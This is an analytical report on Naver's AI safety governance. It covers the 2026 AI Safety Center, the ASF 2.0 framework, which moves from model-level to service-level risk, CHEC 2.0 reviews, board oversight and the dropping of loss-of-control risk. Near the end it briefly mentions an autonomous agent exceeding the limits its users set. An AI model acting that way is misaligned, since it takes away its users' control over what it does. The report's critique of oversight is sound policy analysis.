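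Korean academics are better placed than most foreign raters to learn how Naver works internally. But Lim, the one Naver quoted in its December 2024 release on the Geneva talk, is from an institute that had helped write Naver's ethics principles. His comment is a partner's view and can't replace an independent rating. SaferAI's scores apply to the 2024 framework, which Naver replaced in July 2026 and now calls "ASF Beta".

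## The 2026 safety centre and the rewritten framework

Naver had planned a dedicated safety department for 2025, and set up the AI Safety Center in March 2026. The centre is part of the Chief Corporate Responsibility Officer's (CRO) organisation. Yoo Bongseok, previously head of the Policy/RM division, was due to become CRO on 1 February, according to Asia Business Daily's *NAVER Appoints Three New C-Level Leaders to "Enhance AI Competitiveness"*. The CRO oversees company-wide policy and the risk management system, according to Digital Today.

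Yoo's old division led the working group that chose which AI risks went to the board under the 2024 framework, so Naver has put AI safety under a senior executive who already knew how such risks reached the board. SaferAI found no executive risk officer in that framework, and the CRO partly fills the gap.

Naver (2026) published its rewritten framework, ASF 2.0, on 7 July without naming the safety centre's head or giving the centre's headcount or budget. Song Dae-seop presented the framework at a safety forum in Seoul the next day. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) gives his title as AI Safety Policy Leader, but it is unclear whether he runs the centre. Commitment VI calls for "sufficient resources", which outsiders can't assess without knowing the centre's headcount or budget.

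ASF 2.0 doesn't mention the Future AI Center, where teams were supposed to discuss AI risks under the 2024 framework. Naver still quoted Ha as the unit's head in December 2024, and the copy of the 2024 framework on Naver's website still lists the unit as part of the company's AI governance. Naver may have closed it, merged it into the new centre or left it to do research.

The new reporting line is probably an improvement. The CRO's organisation has less to gain from a launch than the Future AI Center did, since that unit's head also developed Naver's AI. But the safety staff are now a step further from the chief executive. That would matter less if the CRO could stop a release, but ASF 2.0 doesn't give the CRO that power.

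### Three layers and no auditor

Naver divides responsibility for AI safety into three layers:

1. Service teams carry out ASF 2.0 as they develop models and plan and run services, following the AI Safety Center's guidance.
2. The CRO, the risk management working group and the AI Safety Center manage the work and support the teams.
3. The board, with its Risk Management Committee, oversees AI safety and makes the final decisions.

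This looks like the "three lines" model that many companies use to manage risk. In that model, the people who run the business are responsible for its risks, specialist risk staff advise and challenge them, and internal auditors independently check whether both groups are doing their jobs. The board is above all three lines, but Naver has put it where the model has internal audit. ASF 2.0 doesn't give any audit function a role.

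Directors are a poor substitute for auditors because they meet only occasionally and depend on management for most of what they know. An auditor could pick ten recent launches, ask for the safety review of each, and tell the directors how many were missing. Naver's board already had an audit committee in 2022, so Naver could add this check without creating a new body.

Naver pays for independent audits in other areas. Its *Tech for People* web page advertises a transparency report that includes external audits of its privacy compliance. It also advertises security certifications that Naver has held since 2012, which require an independent auditor. The page lists nothing similar for AI safety.

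Outside experts may do some of the checking. In ASF 2.0, Naver promises to seek advice from independent experts on safety evaluations and key decisions. In October, *AI 안전성도 '셀프 점검'에서 외부 검증으로···네카오 대응은* (유, 2026) reported that Naver and its rival Kakao were combining their own evaluations with external verification. Outside testers can find out whether a model gives dangerous answers, but they are less likely to discover that a team skipped its review unless Naver also lets them inspect its records.

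Korean law doesn't require Naver to go further. The lawyers Park, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Corporate Governance 2026* that companies generally need neither an AI committee nor directors who specialise in AI. Directors do have a general duty to supervise risk, and could be liable if the company lacks adequate internal controls for AI. Financial companies must also divide responsibility for risk management among named executives and have the board approve the division. Naver could voluntarily document a similar arrangement for AI, which would satisfy much of Commitment VI's provisions on roles.

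### How independent the centre is

Naver says the centre "maintains its independence" while supporting and training the service teams. The centre is at least separate from those teams in the organisation chart, whereas the Future AI Center was arguably not separate from the developers of HyperCLOVA X.

But Naver doesn't explain what protects this independence. ASF 2.0 has no rule on who can dismiss the centre's head, no protected budget and no right for the centre to report to the directors without going through the CRO. It also doesn't give the centre the power to delay a launch, or specify who decides if the centre and a service team disagree shortly before a release.

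The centre's supporting role also creates a conflict of interest. If the centre advised a team to add a filter and then had to judge whether the filter worked, it would be assessing its own advice, and a bad result would embarrass the centre as well as the team. Risk departments in other companies routinely accept this conflict because staff who never give advice tend to find out about problems late. Internal audit is the usual remedy, so the lack of an auditor weakens the claim of independence too.

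It is unclear whether the centre makes the final judgement. Naver writes that "we" conduct the safety evaluation and "we" determine whether a service meets its standards, but "we" could mean the centre, the service team or both.

### CHEC 2.0 and AI Tab

Naver applies the framework to individual services through CHEC 2.0. The original CHEC was an ethics consultation with no apparent power to bind a service team. The new version also covers safety and runs from the planning of a service to evaluations after launch. The centre provides guidance and works with the service team to apply it. Naver also uses CHEC 2.0 to keep track of how all its services use AI, which it needs to know to oversee them.

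The procedure seems firmer than its predecessor because Naver expects teams to act "in accordance with the guidance" of the centre. However, ASF 2.0 sets out no consequence for ignoring the guidance and no way to appeal against it.

The one named example is AI Tab, an AI service that Naver launched in June 2026. According to Lee, Naver used CHEC 2.0 to review the service's safety at every stage from design to launch. Naver was therefore using the procedure before it published ASF 2.0, which is better than publishing an untried one. But the AI Safety Center was only about three months old when AI Tab launched, and the design work may well have started before the center existed. Lee doesn't mention any problems the review found or any changes Naver made as a result.

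Naver also plans to use CHEC 2.0 on services it has already launched. That would be a real extension if it covers older products whose teams never went through a safety review.

### What the board now oversees

The directors still have the final say, but over a different set of risks.

| | 2024 framework | ASF 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Main object** | AI systems, both models and services | AI services, including those that combine several models |
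| **Risks** | Loss of control and misuse | Harm to life and physical safety, economic harm and unjust discrimination |
| **Timing of assessments** | Every three months, or sooner after a sixfold rise in performance | Before and after launch, with no fixed interval |
| **Strictest result** | Do not deploy | Assess the impact before launch and keep evaluating afterwards |
| **Who decides what reaches the board** | Risk management working group | Not specified |
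| **Final decision** | Board or Risk Management Committee | Board, with the committee named in brackets |

ASF 2.0 has nine categories, which combine its three kinds of harm with three groups to protect: users, other members of society and the "AI service ecosystem". Naver says the categories build on the misuse risks in the 2024 framework, but ASF 2.0 no longer mentions biochemical weapons. It also doesn't mention loss of control.

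In the new matrix, Naver sorts services by domain and likely impact. The "special domain" covers areas where companies use what South Korea's AI Basic Act calls high-impact AI. A high-impact service in this domain needs an impact assessment before launch and safety evaluations afterwards. For a low-impact service in this domain, or a general service with a broad scope, Naver only has to establish suitable safety measures in advance. Narrow, low-impact services get safety measures and then fixes after launch.

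The strictest cell is partly circular, because Naver has to judge that a service will have a high impact before the cell's requirement for an impact assessment applies. The cell also doesn't specify what happens if the assessment goes badly. Naver presumably wouldn't release a service that failed its safety standards, but it has published neither the standards nor a rule against such a release.

In the earlier hypothetical case, testers find that a new general-purpose model can help a user make a toxin. Under the 2024 framework, they could cite a cell that required Naver to withhold the model. Under ASF 2.0, a service built on the model would probably count as general with a broad scope, so the team would have to establish "safety measures suited to the service context". The team might add the same filters under either framework, but ASF 2.0 no longer includes the instruction to withhold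 the model or the 2024 rule that safeguards must have proven effective before deployment.

ASF 2.0 also leaves out part of how risks reach the board. It mentions the working group only in brackets beside the CRO, without stating its task. The group probably still decides which risks to raise with the board, but outsiders have to rely on the older document for that.

### Naver's reasons for the rewrite

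Naver gives three reasons for moving from models to services. The first is its "On-Service AI" strategy of building AI into search, shopping, local services and content, which means the same model may be harmless in one service and risky in another. The second is that its services increasingly combine several models, some of them from other companies. The third is that policy and regulation have changed, above all through the AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026.

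Naver has good reasons to add a review of services. A shopping agent that spends a user's money can do damage that no test of the underlying model would reveal, and Naver can't examine the training of a model it buys. The new framework probably protects ordinary users better than the old one.

They are much weaker reasons to stop assessing models for catastrophic risk. Naver still develops its own models, and a dangerous capability in one of them could affect every service that uses it. The AI Basic Act explains why Naver borrowed a legal category for its matrix, and it may explain the new section on telling users about generative AI. Park, Cho and colleagues describe the Act as mainly about high-impact and generative AI, with an emphasis on transparency, safety, risk management, user protection and human oversight. As they describe it, the Act would not prevent a company from checking its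 models every three months.

Naver may never have taken loss of control very seriously. It said that it did in the English version of its 2024 framework, but it was more guarded in the Korean version. There it wrote that the risk does not rise steadily as performance improves, but that "there is a view" that it could emerge in highly advanced systems. If Naver has since concluded that the worry was exaggerated, it could say so and give its evidence. The Seoul commitments require a public explanation for a change of approach, but Naver has explained only why it added services, not why it removed loss of control.

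The timing is also awkward, because ASF 2.0 ends by describing agents that "autonomously reason and act" within limits set by users. Naver also says there that it will examine risks that need new definitions. An agent that exceeded its users' limits would be a small, fairly concrete example of the problem Naver has just dropped.

Under Commitment VI, which includes adherence to Commitments I to V, the rewritten framework improves the organisation but gives it less of the required work. The 2024 framework had no proper thresholds, but it had an assessment schedule and two cells that blocked a release, and ASF 2.0 has neither. The AI Safety Center could follow the new framework perfectly and still not fulfil most of Commitments II and IV, which cover thresholds and what to do when a model reaches one.

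Naver does not argue in ASF 2.0 that its models no longer match the most advanced ones and therefore fall outside the commitments. It could make that argument, which may be correct, but a company that relies on this argument should tell the public which of its models it no longer regards as frontier AI.

The old schedule most likely no longer applies, since Lee describes ASF 2.0 as an updated version of the earlier framework. But Naver hasn't announced that it has withdrawn it, and the 2024 framework is still on its corporate website. If the schedule does still apply, eight quarterly assessments had fallen due by the time ASF 2.0 came out.

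### The Progress Report

Naver promised in ASF 2.0 to share its safety work regularly through publications such as a NAVER AI Safety Progress Report, and it published the report ten weeks later, on 16 September. According to *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개* (정, 2026), the report contains cases in which Naver applied ASF 2.0 to real services. Naver had disclosed no such cases for the 2024 framework, so this is clear progress on Commitment VII.

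The headline of 이데일리's *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (2026), from the same day, gives figures of 110 risks and 10,000 checks. 유 explains that the 110 items are risks that can arise in AI services, and that Naver identifies and manages them from planning through operation. This list is far more specific than the nine categories in ASF 2.0, and some items may cover dangerous misuse that the framework doesn't spell out.

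The 10,000 checks are hard to interpret. Spread evenly, they would come to about 90 per risk, before being divided among services. A computer could run them all in an afternoon if each check is one test question put to a chatbot, but the number is impressive if each is a review by a person. Outsiders can't tell from either figure how many checks failed, or whether a failure ever delayed a launch. Commitment VII covers governance as well as testing, so in the most useful case Naver would explain who found a problem, who decided what to do about it and whether the directors heard about it.

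No outside rater appears to have scored ASF 2.0 yet. Under SaferAI's criteria, the new text addresses the lack of a central risk function and a senior risk executive, and the Progress Report should help with public reporting. Naver still doesn't name an owner for each risk, describe how staff should escalate an incident, or protect employees who raise concerns. Its website links to an "Integrity Line", but ASF 2.0 doesn't mention it. Naver could also score lower on evaluation frequency, one of its two best scores, because that score depended on the quarterly schedule.

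Independent evidence may come from the Korean government. In June, 이 (2026) reported in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* that South Korea's AI Safety Institute would gradually publish its safety evaluations of major Korean and foreign models. It had kept them private since its launch in November 2024. Naver lists the institute among its partners. If the published results include HyperCLOVA X, outsiders could compare them with Naver's own account.

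### The edited 2024 document

The PDF of the 2024 framework on Naver's corporate website has an initial publication date of 17 June 2024, but its title page lists the AI Safety Center as the document's manager. Naver didn't create the centre until March 2026, so it must have edited the file more than 20 months after the initial publication date. The PDF has no revision date or list of changes. The Korean edition lists the same manager and also lacks a revision date and list of changes.

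The version Naver posted on its CLOVA site in August 2024 has no line about a manager. Otherwise, the two English texts match on the points that matter most for governance, which are the three bodies, the quarterly and sixfold triggers, and the "do not deploy" cell, so Naver doesn't seem to have rewritten its old promises.

The PDF does have a closing section, "Looking Ahead", that the August posting lacks. In it, Naver promises more concrete governance and plans to build the ASF into CHEC and work with AI safety institutes in Korea and abroad. Naver may have written this in June 2024 and left it out of the web version. But South Korea's institute didn't open until November 2024, so Naver either wrote the passage later or was anticipating the institute. The date matters a little, because the AI Safety Center and CHEC 2.0 would be the result of a plan if the promise dates from 2024, but would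 only look planned if Naver added it later.

The office that inherited the file most likely changed the manager's name as a routine update, but a reader who opens the PDF today could easily conclude that Naver had an AI Safety Center in 2024. In August 2026, Naver's AI safety page offered ASF 2.0 for download, but not the 2024 framework or a history of changes. To learn what Naver has dropped, readers have to find the old document and compare the two line by line.
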